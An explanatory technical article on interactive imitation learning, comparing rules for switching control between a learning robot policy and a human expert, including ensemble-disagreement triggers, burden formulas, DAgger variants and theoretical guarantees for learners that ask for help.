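# Ensemble disagreement and hysteresis thresholds for switching control between a learner and a human expert

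## Why a learner and an expert share control, and what switching costs

Imitation learning trains a robot, or any other agent that acts step by step, on examples of someone doing the task well. In interactive imitation learning, training continues while the agent works. The learner (the policy being trained) acts most of the time, and an expert takes over when the learner seems likely to go wrong. The expert is a person or, in many simulations, a trained program used in place of one. Control passes to the expert in a handover and back to the learner in a return, and the period of expert control between them is an intervention. The expert's actions during an intervention keep the task from failing and give the learner new examples to imitate.

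When a learner and a human expert share control, they need a rule for when to switch. One approach is to measure how much several separately trained policies disagree about the next action, and to give the expert control when disagreement is high. The learner regains control only when disagreement falls below a second, lower threshold, which prevents rapid switching back and forth. The first reason for using such a rule is the way plain imitation fails.

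### How a cloned policy goes astray

*Query-Efficient Imitation Learning for End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (Zhang and Cho, 2016) sets out the problem for a car. The state is everything about the road and traffic that affects what happens next. An action is a steering angle and a decision whether to brake. A policy maps what the driver can observe of the state, such as one frame from a front-facing camera, to an action. The most obvious way to get a policy is behaviour cloning, which means recording an expert driving and fitting a function to the recorded pairs of observation and action by supervised learning, for instance by minimising the average squared difference between the function's actions and the expert's. Behaviour cloning goes back at least to ALVINN, a small neural network of the late 1980s that steered a vehicle from a camera image and a range-finder map.

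The recordings cover a fairly small set of states, because a good driver keeps the car well away from the verge and from other cars. The clone is imperfect, so it eventually steers a little too far and reaches a state the expert never visited. Because it has no example to follow there, its next action is more likely to be wrong and may carry it even further from the states in the recordings. Researchers call this compounding error.

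Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, state that a learner's total cost can exceed the expert's by as much as T²ε, where T is the number of steps in the task, ε is the probability that the learner errs in a state drawn from the expert's own runs, and each step costs between 0 and 1. One factor of T arises because each step is a new chance to make a first mistake, and the other because a first mistake can spoil every step after it. For example, a learner that errs once in a thousand steps would average 0.1 mistakes in a 100-step run if it stayed among the expert's states, but the bound allows its total cost to exceed the expert's by 10.

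Recording more demonstrations of the same kind does not always help. Ross and colleagues trained a controller to steer in Super Tux Kart, a racing game, on a track that floats in space, and counted how often the kart fell off per lap. Adding more laps from the human expert did not reduce the falls, because the laps were nearly all alike and seldom showed how to recover from a mistake. In Super Mario Bros., the expert was a planning program that always jumped well before an obstacle. The learner trained to imitate it often got stuck against obstacles, a position that never appeared in the expert's demonstrations.

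### DAgger

Ross and colleagues propose DAgger (Dataset Aggregation) as a remedy. DAgger first trains a policy on recordings of the expert doing the task. That policy then runs, and the expert supplies the correct action for every state it reaches, including the bad ones. DAgger adds these state-action pairs to the earlier data, trains a new policy on everything collected so far, and repeats the cycle. After 15 rounds of one lap each, the kart no longer fell off the track.

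The guarantee improves as well. If the learner's error rate is ε on the states that it reaches itself, its extra cost is at most uTε, where u is the most that one wrong action can add to the total cost if the expert acts from then on. If the expert can recover within a few steps, u is a small constant and the bound grows in proportion to T instead of T². If the mistake can't be repaired, u can be as large as T, and the bound grows with T² again. Every scheme in which an expert takes over after an error has the same limitation, because a handover helps little when the expert can no longer recover.

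DAgger also has a version in which the expert and learner share control. At each step, the system executes the expert's action with probability β and the learner's otherwise, and β shrinks from round to round. In the Mario experiment, halving β each round gave an average distance of 3,030, slightly more than the 2,980 reached when the learner acted alone after the first round. Ross and colleagues suggest that a learner acting alone gets stuck in one place in the early rounds and fills the dataset with nearly identical scenes, whereas an occasional expert action moves it on to new ones.

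Later theory has complicated the argument for interaction. Foster, Block and Misra (2024), in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, show that the quadratic penalty can be avoided without interaction. If training uses the logarithmic loss, which scores a policy by the probability it gives to the expert's action, and the policy uses the same parameters at every time step, then a clone's shortfall relative to a deterministic expert grows only linearly with T. Interaction cannot improve on this without further assumptions about the policies. But Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie (2025), in *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous*, point out that the result requires a very exact match to the expert, which a learner can achieve with discrete actions but not with continuous ones such as motor commands. They construct systems in which disturbances die away quickly on their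 own, yet the errors of a smooth, deterministic clone still grow exponentially with the length of the task. Policies that commit to several actions at a time, or that generate actions by diffusion (refining random noise step by step), can avoid this growth, as can plain cloning if the demonstrations cover a wide enough spread of states. If the system itself may be unstable, no method that learns only from recordings can rule out exponential growth.

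These are worst cases. Foster and colleagues cloned an expert controlling a simulated walking robot, whose actions are continuous, and found that the clone's shortfall did not grow with the length of the walk. Still, the theoretical case for interaction is strongest in continuous control, where most experiments on switching take place, and roboticists continue to find that corrections help. *DexHiL* (Han, Chen and colleagues, 2026) let people correct a robot arm and hand while it worked. The policy was a vision-language-action model, a large network that turns camera images and a written instruction into movements. Training on the corrections beat fine-tuning on offline data alone by an average of 25% in success rate.

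### What the labels cost

The original DAgger requires an expert action in every state it collects. This is easy when the expert is a program but slow when the expert is a person, and Zhang and Cho note that constant labelling soon exhausts a human driver. The labels also get worse, because people steer by feedback, and the car doesn't respond to their steering when the learner is driving and they only supply the action they would have taken.

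The coin-tossing version restores some of the feedback, but in a form that may be no better. Kelly, Sidrane and colleagues (2018) argue in *HG-DAgger* that when control jumps between two drivers from one step to the next, the person experiences it as lag in the controls and begins to over-correct, much as pilots sometimes set an aircraft oscillating while trying to steady it. Switching between two policies can be unstable even if each is stable on its own. In their simulated driving task, DAgger's performance became erratic in the later rounds, as the learner's share of control rose. They hypothesize that the perceived lag was the cause, but did not test this separately.

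DAgger also poses a safety risk, because it puts a half-trained policy in charge of a real machine to see where it goes wrong. Kelly and colleagues trained on a real car only with simulated obstacles and a safety driver aboard, while a second person supplied the expert's actions from an auxiliary wheel. Correcting a physical robot also takes time. *SteerUMI* (Xu, Li and colleagues, 2026) replaced the robot during data collection with handheld instrumented grippers, and each round took a third less time than the same round with corrections on a physical robot.

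Letting the expert take control for whole stretches addresses several of these problems at once. The expert gets real feedback on their actions, labels only part of the run, and can stop the learner before it does damage.

### Who decides, and what they know

In a human-gated scheme, the expert decides when to take and return control. The standard example is HG-DAgger (human-gated DAgger). In its road test, the expert took control by turning the wheel and returned it by pressing a button, and only the expert's actions while in control entered the dataset. In a robot-gated scheme, the learning system computes a score for the current state and calls the expert when the score passes a threshold.

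Human gating relies on the expert's judgement, so the expert must watch all the time. Kelly and colleagues concede that their method does not suit tasks in which a person cannot quickly spot and react to danger. Hoque, Balakrishna and colleagues (2021), in *ThriftyDAgger*, add that human gating scales badly when a few people oversee many robots. A robot-gated scheme frees the expert to do something else between calls, but if the score is poor, the learner may fail without calling anybody.

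Robot-gated and human-gated schemes both involve two decisions, when to hand over control and when to return it, and these rest on different information. Cai, Peng and Zhou (2025), in *Robot-Gated Interactive Imitation Learning with Adaptive Intervention Mechanism*, write the decisions as two functions. The switch-to-human function depends on the state and the learner's proposed action, and the continue-with-human function also depends on the expert's action. Before a handover, a robot-gated system can only estimate how far the learner is from the expert, but during an intervention it can measure the distance at every step because it has both actions. In human-gated schemes, returning control is, if anything, the harder decision because, as Hoque, Balakrishna and colleagues (2021) observe in *LazyDAgger*, the expert has to guess how the learner will behave once it has control again.

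The two decisions also go wrong in different ways. Handing control to the expert too late can make the run fail. Returning it to the learner too early may only mean that the expert has to take over again a moment later, but these repeated interventions are a burden too.

### The burden formula

The LazyDAgger paper supplies the count. Its authors define the expert's burden B, the expected time cost of one episode, as

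B = L·C + D

Here C is the expected number of context switches in the episode, D is the expected number of actions the expert takes, and L is the switching latency, the time the expert loses to each switch. A context switch is any change of who is in control, in either direction. When called, the expert has to interrupt other work, take the robot's controls and understand the situation well enough to act. Time is measured in expert actions, so B is too. Training should bring the learner as close to the expert as possible while keeping B under a limit the expert has set.

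Suppose the expert intervenes ten times and takes two actions each time. That makes 20 switches and 20 expert actions, so the burden is 20L + 20. If the expert instead intervenes twice and takes ten actions each time, there are still 20 expert actions but only four switches, and the burden is 4L + 20. The two burdens are equal at L = 0, but they are 40 and 24 at L = 1, and 300 and 76 at L = 14. This example holds the number of expert actions fixed. In practice, a rule that lengthens interventions to reduce switching usually adds expert actions too, so whether it lowers the burden depends on L.

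Drivers taking over from automated cars offer a rough analogy for the size of L in practice. *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions* (Liang, Calvert and van Lint, 2026) cites an analysis of 520 takeover cases in which drivers took a mean of 2.72 seconds to regain control, with averages in individual studies ranging from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds. Takeover times are skewed towards the long end, and demanding side tasks tend to lengthen them. For a controller that acts five times a second, as the one in the kart game did, 2.72 seconds is about 14 actions. These drivers were already at the wheel, and someone who has to walk across a room to a robot will need far longer. But if a single action is a complete pick-and-pull of a piece of cloth, L may be close to 1 even for a slow person. The formula also assumes that the robot can pause while it waits for its expert, which a car at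 speed cannot do, so a slow switch in a car reduces safety as well as taking time.

### Different ways of counting

ThriftyDAgger, a later paper from largely the same group, uses some of the same letters for different quantities. Its formula is B = C·(L + I), where C counts only switches from learner to expert (interventions), L is the latency summed over both directions, and I is the number of expert actions in one intervention. If we keep L as the latency of a single switch, ten interventions of two actions each give 10·(2L + 2), or 20L + 20 as before. Combining C from one paper with L from the other makes the latency term wrong by a factor of two.

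Published switching figures are hard to compare because some count context switches and others count interventions, which usually involve two switches each, one to the expert and one back. Hoque and colleagues use SafeDAgger, Zhang and Cho's robot-gated method, as a baseline in both the LazyDAgger and ThriftyDAgger papers. The LazyDAgger paper reports 5.3 switches per trial for SafeDAgger on a fabric-folding task, and the ThriftyDAgger paper reports 4.00 interventions per episode on a peg-insertion task, or about 8 switches. SafeDAgger therefore switched more on peg insertion, even though the reported figure is lower. The conversion is approximate because a trial can end with the expert still in control. This must have happened at least once in LazyDAgger's ten fabric trials, because the total of 21 switches, reported as 1.05 interventions per trial, is odd. The ThriftyDAgger paper's averages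 also cover only successful episodes, while the fabric figures cover all ten trials.

Neither formula includes the time an expert spends watching, so both understate the burden of human-gated schemes. In the ThriftyDAgger user study, participants played a card-matching game between requests for help from three simulated robots. Under HG-DAgger, they had to stop playing and watch the robots throughout, but B does not include this time. Cai and colleagues instead count "expert-involved steps", which are all the steps during which the expert must pay attention. In their driving simulation, HG-DAgger used about 900 expert actions and Ensemble-DAgger, a robot-gated method that relies on ensemble disagreement, used 2,000. Both required 2,000 expert-involved steps, because the expert in HG-DAgger also had to watch the learner drive. However, this measure ignores switching, and the experts in that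 experiment were neural networks, so it could not show how interruptions affect people.

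## The case for handing over when an ensemble disagrees

A robot-gated system can compute ensemble disagreement without knowing the expert's action. The designer trains several policies, often five or ten, on the expert's demonstrations, and the system compares the actions they output at every step. While those actions are similar, the learner acts, usually by executing their average.

The case for calling the expert when an ensemble's policies disagree depends on two claims. The first is that the policies agree in states like those in their training data and disagree elsewhere. The second is that the states where they disagree are the dangerous ones. Either claim can be false while the other holds, because the first is about neural networks and the second is about the task.

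### Why separately trained networks drift apart

A neural network starts with random weights, and training adjusts them until the outputs match the examples. In a large network, very many settings of the weights do this about equally well, so two networks with different starting weights end up as different functions. Training makes them nearly coincide on the training examples but does not make them agree elsewhere. *Randomized Prior Functions for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Osband, Aslanides and Cassirer, 2018) states that, given enough capacity and training, the members of an ensemble agree at observed data, but where data are scarce their predictions depend on how each one happens to generalise.

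A linear policy shows the mechanism exactly. Suppose the action is w₁x₁ + w₂x₂, where x₁ and x₂ describe the state, and x₂ was zero in every demonstration. The demonstrations determine w₁ but not w₂. Changing w₂ has no effect on the training error, so gradient descent, the usual training method, never moves it, and each ensemble member keeps the w₂ it started with. If the starting weights have variance α², the members' actions have variance α²x₂², which is zero in any state like those demonstrated and grows with the square of the distance from them. *Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind* (Young, 2026) gives the general form as α²‖Px‖², where Px is the part of the input that the training data leave unconstrained.

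The formula also shows a weakness in using disagreement to trigger a handover, because the data determine where disagreement is zero, but the programmer's choice of α determines how large it is everywhere else. Suppose x₂ = 3 and the handover threshold is 0.05. With α = 0.1 the variance is 0.09 and the expert takes over. With α = 0.05 it is 0.0225 and the learner keeps control, although both ensembles learned the same thing from the same demonstrations. Young concludes that disagreement reflects the training procedure rather than the uncertainty left by the data. This is less of a problem for a switching rule than for a probability estimate, since the designer can tune the threshold to the ensemble and, in the linear case, α rescales every state's score by the same factor, though a threshold tuned for one ensemble may not suit another.

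The ranking of states may also be unreliable in nonlinear models. Ensembles are usually compared with a Gaussian process, a statistical model whose uncertainty about a new input depends in a known way on how similar that input is to the training inputs. *Theoretical Limitations of Ensembles in the Age of Overparameterization* (Dern, Cunningham and Pleiss, 2024) studies simplified networks in which only the last layer learns and which have more random features than training points. If the features follow a Gaussian distribution, the variance across members is proportional to the Gaussian process's uncertainty. With features more like those of real networks, it need not be. The variance then measures the expected squared difference between a member's prediction and that of an infinitely wide version of the same model. With six training points and 200 features of a common type, the variance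 and the Gaussian process's uncertainty differed substantially across the range of inputs.

Another way to make the members differ is to train each one on a bootstrap sample. The sample is as large as the original dataset but drawn from it at random with replacement, so it contains only about 63% of the distinct examples. A situation that the expert demonstrated once or twice will be missing from some members' samples, and those members will have to extrapolate from other examples. Hoque and colleagues build the ThriftyDAgger ensemble this way. However, Lakshminarayanan, Pritzel and Blundell (2016), in *Simple and Scalable Predictive Uncertainty Estimation using Deep Ensembles*, found that random starting weights and a random order of examples were enough, and that bootstrapping made their results worse. They trained every network on the full dataset, since deep networks generally do better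 with more data.

Neither method guarantees diversity. Osband and colleagues point out that if every reward an agent has seen is zero, a bootstrap ensemble may learn to predict zero everywhere, because every resample of the data also contains only zeros. Similarly, if an expert only drove down a straight road with the wheel centred, five networks trained on that data might all keep the wheel centred at the first bend. Osband and colleagues' remedy is to add to each member a random function that training cannot change. The trainable part learns to cancel this function on the training data, but the random functions still differ away from the data, which gives the ensemble a built-in source of disagreement there.

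### Missing data and an inconsistent expert

A learner can be unsure of the expert's next action because it has seen too few examples (epistemic uncertainty) or because the expert acts differently on different occasions in the same state (aleatoric uncertainty). Osband and colleagues illustrate the distinction with a coin. After one head and one tail, an observer knows little about whether the coin is fair. After a thousand of each, the observer is almost certain that it is, but can predict the next toss no better than before. More demonstrations reduce only epistemic uncertainty, so a handover rule should respond to that and largely ignore aleatoric uncertainty.

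Ensembles trained on squared error do roughly this, so their members can come to agree on an action the expert never takes. Suppose an expert steers round a box in the road, half the time to the left (−0.5) and half the time to the right (+0.5). The action that minimises squared error is the average, 0, which drives into the box. If each member learns the average of its own bootstrap sample, the variance between members is about 0.25/n after the expert has passed the box n times. After four passes it is 0.0625, which is above a threshold of 0.05, so the expert takes over. After a hundred it is 0.0025, so the learner keeps control and hits the box. *EnsembleDAgger* (Menda, Driggs-Campbell and Kochenderfer, 2018), the main study of handover by disagreement, avoids this problem by assuming that the expert mostly has one preferred action in each state.

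Policies that can represent several options avoid the collision but make disagreement harder to interpret. If one member proposes left and another right, the variance is high even though both actions are sound. Petrazzini and Antonelo (2026), in *Disagreement-Regularized Imitation Learning for Image-Based Continuous Control with Gaussian and Beta Policies*, warn that disagreement between such policies may reflect a real choice of actions rather than ignorance. In that case, a handover rule based on disagreement would call an expert who isn't needed.

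It is possible to estimate the two kinds of uncertainty separately. Lakshminarayanan and colleagues have each network m output a mean μₘ and a variance σₘ² for its prediction. The variance of the combined prediction is then

total variance = (average of the σₘ²) + (variance of the μₘ)

The first term is the members' own estimate of the noise, and the second is their disagreement. *JUCAL* (2026) makes the same division for classifiers. If every member rates all the classes as equally likely, the uncertainty comes from noise, and if each member confidently predicts a different class, it comes from missing knowledge. A rule based on ensemble disagreement uses only the second term. On a small test problem, Lakshminarayanan and colleagues found that the spread of networks trained on squared error was a worse guide to total uncertainty than a learned variance. But total uncertainty is unsuitable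 for a handover rule because it is also high where the expert is merely inconsistent.

### The variance formula

Most actions have several components, such as one torque for each joint. Hoque and colleagues compute the variance of each component across the ensemble and average over the components. With M members and K components, the disagreement in state s is

V(s) = (1/K) Σₖ (1/M) Σₘ (aₘₖ − āₖ)²

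where aₘₖ is component k of the action that member m proposes, and āₖ is the average of that component over the members.

Suppose five ensemble members each propose only a steering command between −1 and 1, and the handover threshold is 0.05. In one state they propose 0.10, 0.12, 0.09, 0.11 and 0.13. The average is 0.11, the squared deviations add up to 0.0010, and V = 0.0002, so the learner acts. In another state they propose −0.4, 0.1, 0.3, 0.6 and −0.1. The average is 0.10, the squared deviations add up to 0.58, and V = 0.116, so the expert acts. The two averages are almost the same, so a system that used only the average command would not have detected anything unusual about the second state.

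Disagreement can reveal an error only if the ensemble's members make different errors. Suppose all five members propose 0.6 where the expert would steer −0.2. The variance is zero, so the learner acts. Lowering the threshold can't help, because variance can't be negative.

Averaging the variance over components can also hide strong disagreement about one of them. Suppose a robot has six joints, and the variance among the members' predictions is 0.116 for one joint and 0.0002 for each of the other five. The average is 0.0195, well under the threshold, so the learner keeps control. Using the largest component variance would catch this case but would cause more handovers. The components also need a common scale, since a joint angle measured in degrees would otherwise outweigh a gripper command that runs from 0 to 1.

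Other formulas can also miss disagreement. In a simulated car-racing task, Petrazzini and Antonelo score disagreement as aᵀΣa, where a is the learner's action and Σ is the covariance matrix of the five ensemble members' proposed actions. They use the score to reward the learner for staying in familiar states, not to trigger handovers. The score counts only disagreement along the direction of the chosen action, and it grows with the square of the action's size. It is therefore zero when the learner does not steer, brake or accelerate, however much the members disagree.

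### EnsembleDAgger

Under Menda and colleagues' doubt rule, the learner may act only if the variance of the ensemble's actions is at most a threshold χ. They compared this with a discrepancy rule, under which the learner may act only if the squared distance between its average action and the expert's action is at most a threshold τ. Their method, EnsembleDAgger, combines the two rules, so the learner acts if it passes both tests and the expert acts otherwise. The system makes this decision at each step, regardless of who was in control before.

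The discrepancy rule measures the learner's error directly, but Menda and colleagues argue that the same error can be harmless in one place and disastrous in another. A car can safely stray a metre from the expert's line on an empty plain, but not beside a wall. The ideal rule would tolerate less deviation as the system got closer to a failure, but a learner with no model of its surroundings can't calculate how close it is.

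Using ensemble variance as a substitute for a measure of danger assumes that the expert keeps a margin between the system and anything dangerous. The demonstrated states are then mostly safe, and states unlike them are more likely to be near a failure. Ensemble variance is high in unfamiliar states, so high variance should indicate danger. This reasoning fails for tasks in which the expert must regularly work close to danger, such as bringing a fork to someone's mouth, because these states are both familiar and hazardous. Menda and colleagues acknowledge this limit. The opposite error, treating a safe but unfamiliar state as dangerous, causes only an unnecessary handover.

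The discrepancy rule also requires more of the expert than the doubt rule. The expert must supply an action at every step, even when the learner ends up acting. The doubt rule needs only the ensemble, so the expert can do something else until it triggers. Combining the two rules removes this advantage, because the expert must act when doubt is high and must still supply an action for the discrepancy check when doubt is low. The discrepancy rule can spare the expert this work only if the system predicts the discrepancy instead of measuring it.

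Menda and colleagues' experiments test whether ensemble disagreement is a good guide to when the learner may safely act, and whether the learner improves faster as a result. They do not measure the burden on the expert. Saving the expert's time was not the aim, and the experts were programs that labelled every state visited, whether the learner or the expert was in control.

### The pendulum test

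Menda and colleagues first tested the rules on balancing a simulated inverted pendulum. Its state consists only of an angle and an angular velocity, so they could map the states in which each rule let the learner act. The learner was an ensemble of ten networks, and the expert was a control law with limited torque. From some states even the expert could not bring the pendulum upright, so reaching one was a failure that a handover could not fix.

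For a fair comparison, they gave both rules the same permitted volume, the fraction of the map on which the learner may act, so the rules differed only in where the learner could act. Before each round of training, they searched for the values of χ and τ that produced exactly this volume, which they let grow from round to round.

The doubt rule gave the learner control in states around those the expert had already labelled. The learner carried the pendulum to the edge of this region, and the expert then took over and showed it what to do beyond. Under the discrepancy rule, the states where the learner had control were scattered across the state space. Some were states where the learner's untrained guess happened to match the expert's control law, and these were often dangerous. Near the demonstrated states, the rule restricted the learner so tightly that the new data were hardly more informative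 than plain demonstrations. After three rounds, the learner trained under the doubt rule could balance the pendulum alone from a much larger set of starting states.

Choosing thresholds by this search requires knowing the expert's action everywhere on the map, which is impossible in real applications. In a second version, Menda and colleagues fixed the thresholds in advance and repeated six rounds of training 30 times. With χ = 0.001, the doubt rule produced no failures in any of the 180 trajectories. The discrepancy rule sometimes failed at both τ = 0.1 and τ = 0.05, and the stricter setting reduced failures but slowed learning.

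With the fixed thresholds, the discrepancy rule let the learner act on a part of the map many times larger than the doubt rule did, and some of its extra failures may come from that. But if the doubt rule had merely been more cautious, its learner should have learned less, whereas it actually learned more. Fewer failures and faster learning together are good evidence that doubt picked better states in this task. The task also suits the assumption well, because the demonstrations run towards the upright position, away from the states where the expert loses control.

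### The HalfCheetah test

The second test used HalfCheetah, a simulated two-legged runner with 18 numbers in each observation and six in each action. Menda and colleagues trained the expert by reinforcement learning. The learner was an ensemble of five small networks, trained over seven rounds that each added one trajectory of at most 100 steps.

They tried five settings of each rule, with χ from 0.02 to 0.5 and τ from 0.2 to 5.0, and five settings of the conjunction, which paired the χ and τ values in order from strictest to loosest. They sampled each setting's performance 100 times. They measured the learner's score when it ran alone, added up over the seven rounds, which rewards fast learning. They also measured the joint score of the learner and expert as a proxy for safety, because this task has no definite failure states. Looser thresholds generally help the learner but lower the joint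 score, so a fair comparison of the rules uses their whole curves.

For the same loss in the joint score, the doubt rule produced a better learner than the discrepancy rule. Letting the learner act only when both rules allowed it always raised the joint score, as expected, because the learner then acted less often than under either rule alone. At χ = 0.05 and τ = 0.5, this conjunction also produced a slightly better learner than the doubt rule alone, but the other settings showed no consistent gain. The five pairs of χ and τ all lie on a single line, so a better combination may exist elsewhere.

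The two experiments, run in simulation with programs as experts, support using doubt rather than discrepancy to decide when a learner should act. They offer less support for using both. A designer who cares about the expert's time would lose the main advantage of the doubt rule in exchange for a gain that appeared in only one of five settings.

### What theory offers a learner that asks

The experiments don't settle whether disagreement is a sound reason to ask for help in general, but under strict conditions it is. *Knows What It Knows* (Li, Littman and Walsh, 2008) defines a kind of learner that may answer "I don't know" a limited number of times but must otherwise be right. Each time it answers "I don't know", it receives the correct answer.

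Their simplest algorithm starts with a finite list of hypotheses, one of which is true. Each hypothesis gives a definite answer for every input. If all the remaining hypotheses agree, the learner gives their answer, which must be correct because the true hypothesis is among them. If they differ, the learner asks for help and removes every hypothesis that was wrong. Each request removes at least one, so a list of H hypotheses leads to at most H − 1 requests and no errors.

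In one of their examples, a bar has n regular customers. One customer starts a fight whenever present, unless a certain other customer is there to keep the peace. The owner wants to predict from the guest list whether there will be a fight. There are n(n − 1) ways to assign the roles of troublemaker and peacekeeper, so with ten customers the owner has 90 hypotheses and needs to say "I don't know" on at most 89 evenings. An owner who instead memorised the outcome for each possible guest list could have to say it on 1,024 evenings.

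The guarantee holds even if an adversary chooses the inputs. This matters in imitation learning, where the learner's own mistakes can lead it away from the states the expert visits. But a learner that must never be wrong can need many requests. For some simple classes of rules over n yes-or-no features, the number of requests can grow exponentially with n, whereas a learner allowed to guess would make only about n mistakes.

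The learner also has to make more requests if the expert is noisy. If the expert's choice in some state resembles the toss of a biased coin, one answer is not enough to estimate the bias. Li and colleagues show that estimating it to within ε, with a probability of error of at most δ, takes (1/2ε²) ln(2/δ) observations. For ε = 0.1 and δ = 0.05, that is 185 requests for a single state.

### A guarantee for noisy experts and a world that never resets

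*Fully General Online Imitation Learning* (Cohen, Hutter and Nanda, 2021) extends the idea to stochastic experts and to environments that never restart. Most theory of imitation learning assumes that the learner can fail and try again in an identical copy of the environment, but here it must learn during a single continuous run.

The learner begins with a finite or countable list of candidate policies, each with a prior weight, and updates the weights by Bayes' rule every time it sees the expert act. At each step it ranks the candidates by weight and selects every candidate whose weight is at least α times the combined weight of itself and all those ranked above it. (This α is unrelated to the starting weights of a network.) For each action, the learner finds the lowest probability that any selected candidate gives to it, and takes the action with that probability. These lowest probabilities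 usually add up to less than 1, and with the remaining probability the learner asks the expert to act.

For example, suppose three candidates have weights 0.90, 0.09 and 0.01, and α = 0.05. The second qualifies because 0.09 is more than 0.05 × 0.99, but the third doesn't because 0.01 is less than 0.05 × 1. If the first candidate goes left with probability 0.9 and the second with probability 0.6, the lowest probabilities are 0.6 for left and 0.1 for right, and the learner asks with the remaining probability of 0.3. If both candidates went left with probability 0.5, the lowest probabilities would add up to 1, and the learner would choose at random without asking. An erratic expert therefore causes no requests once the candidates agree on the probability of each action, so the rule separates missing knowledge from noise, as a handover rule should.

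Write θₜ for the probability of asking at step t, |A| for the number of possible actions, and w for the prior weight of the expert's true policy. The expected sum of θₜ³ over an endless run is at most

|A| · α⁻³ · (24/w + 12)

Because the sum is finite, the probability of asking must shrink towards zero, though the learner may still ask infinitely often. The probability that the true policy always stays among the top candidates is at least 1 − α/w. If it does, the learner's action probabilities converge to the expert's.

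Cohen and colleagues also prove that an event that is sufficiently unlikely when the expert acts remains unlikely when the learner does. The proof assumes that the world responds to an action in the same way whoever chose it. Unlike earlier theory, it doesn't assume a limit on how bad the event could be, so it is relevant to irreversible accidents.

The theorem's constants are far too large for practical use. In a toy example, the learner imitated a travel agent who recommended restaurants to three fussy clients. The list held 3¹² candidates, about half a million, and α was 10⁻¹⁴. Over 20 runs of 32,768 steps each, the learner asked an average of 487 times per run, and no client ever left. A client wanted a recommendation in only three steps out of eight, so the learner asked on about 4% of the occasions that called for a decision. Yet if all candidates start with equal weight, the bound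 for this example is about 2 × 10⁵⁰, although the sum it limits cannot exceed 32,768 in a run of that length. The experiment suggests that requests can die away quickly, but the theorem only establishes that they die away eventually.

Making α ten times smaller lowers the bound on the risk of losing the true policy by a factor of ten, but raises the bound on requests by a factor of a thousand. Choosing α well requires an estimate of w, and Cohen and colleagues have no general method for estimating it.

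*Selective Sampling and Imitation Learning via Online Regression* (2023) bounds the number of requests to a noisy expert in terms of the eluder dimension of the hypothesis class. This is roughly the length of the longest sequence of inputs in which, at each input, hypotheses that agree on all the earlier ones can still differ. The paper also proves that, without further assumptions, no algorithm with the same guarantee on errors can avoid this dependence. *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* (2024) considers a learner that must keep the probability of ever causing a catastrophe low. The goal is for the learner to perform nearly as well as its mentor while its rate of requests falls to zero.

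### Where a neural ensemble departs from the theory

An ensemble of five or ten networks resembles these learners but breaks most of the assumptions behind their guarantees. The most serious problem is that no member of the ensemble is the expert's policy. In the framework of Li and colleagues, agreement proves that an answer is right because one of the hypotheses that agree is the true one. Without a true policy among its members, a neural ensemble can agree on a wrong answer. Cohen and colleagues concede that even their much longer list will often fail to include a human expert.

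The theory also keeps every hypothesis that still fits the evidence, whereas an ensemble keeps only a few similar ones. Its members usually share an architecture, a training method and most of their data, so they can make the same mistakes. Khan and Šiljak (2026), in *Nothing to Disagree About*, found an example in models that predict how a pushed block will move. A slippery floor multiplied the prediction error by 2.79, while disagreement fell to 0.77 of its normal level. They argue that adding members of the same kind would not help, because no such member takes account of how the block responds to a push.

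The limit on the number of requests doesn't carry over either. In the finite case, each answer eliminates a hypothesis for good, so the requests must end. After an intervention, a neural ensemble retrains all its members on the enlarged dataset. They will probably agree more in the state where the expert helped, but they may start to disagree in another state where they agreed before. Networks with continuous outputs also never agree exactly, so a handover rule must tolerate some disagreement. The theorem for finite lists of exact hypotheses doesn't specify how much.

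More data of the same kind may not fix the problem. Young constructs a case with two regions, in which all the training data come from the first and reveal nothing about the correct answer in the second. More data from the first region would leave the learner just as ignorant about the second, while a single example from the second, which an intervention there would provide, would end that ignorance. But Young also proves that if training leads every member to the same best predictor, as can happen when networks train on a great many related tasks, their disagreement shrinks to zero while the ignorance remains. A system that waits for disagreement would then enter the second region without calling the expert.

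## The case for other automatic triggers: predicted discrepancy and predicted failure

When the members of an ensemble agree on a wrong action, a rule based on disagreement leaves the learner in control. Some researchers have therefore trained a separate network to predict when the learner needs help. SafeDAgger's network predicts whether the learner's action will differ from the expert's. ThriftyDAgger keeps ensemble disagreement but adds a network that predicts whether the learner will complete the task. The newer Adaptive Intervention Mechanism predicts whether the expert would want to step in.

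### SafeDAgger's classifier

Zhang and Cho train a classifier, which they call a safety policy, to predict whether the learner's action in the current state will be close to the expert's. They start from states in which they know the expert's action, and calculate the action discrepancy in each one:

d = ‖a − a*‖²

Here a is the learner's action and a* is the expert's. The label y is 1 (safe) if d is at most a threshold τ, and 0 (unsafe) if it is larger. The classifier outputs a probability p that the state is safe, and training minimises the average over the labelled states of

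−y log p − (1 − y) log(1 − p)

This is the binary cross-entropy, a standard loss for yes-or-no predictions that is largest when the classifier is confident and wrong. In a safe state, the loss is 0.11 if p = 0.9 and 2.30 if p = 0.1.

Some of the labelled states come from expert driving that the learner has not trained on. A network usually makes smaller errors on its training examples than on new ones, so a classifier trained only on the learner's training examples would underestimate the learner's errors.

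The classifier needs the expert's actions for training but not for making predictions. At every step, the learner drives if the classifier rates the state safe, and the expert drives otherwise. The same test determines both when the expert takes over and when the learner regains control, even though the true discrepancy is available during an intervention. Hoque and colleagues point out in the LazyDAgger paper that a wrong prediction can therefore end the intervention too early.

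Predicting the learner's errors may be easier than driving. Zhang and Cho suggest that the classifier might only have to tell a crowded road from an empty one, and their trained classifier seemed to respond mainly to other cars and sharp bends. A classifier can also catch errors that an ensemble misses because its members agree. In the earlier example, all five members steer 0.6 instead of −0.2, so the discrepancy is 0.64, and a classifier that has learned from similar states should switch control to the expert. In states unlike its training data, however, the classifier must extrapolate, as the learner does, and its first training states all come from the expert's driving.

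In each training round, only the states that the classifier rates unsafe enter the dataset, labeled with the expert's actions. The learner and the classifier then train again.

The driving results date from 2016 and are now mainly of historical interest. Zhang and Cho used TORCS, a car-racing simulator, with seven tracks for training and three for testing. The expert was a rule-based program with access to the positions and speeds of the other cars, while the learner had only a camera image. They measured discrepancy only in steering, which ranged from −1 to 1, and set τ to 0.0025, so a state counted as unsafe if the two steering commands differed by more than 0.05. About 22% of the initial training examples were unsafe. After behaviour cloning, the learner drove badly alone but perfectly with handovers to the expert. The expert was in control for 7.11% of the time on empty tracks and 10.81%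 in traffic.

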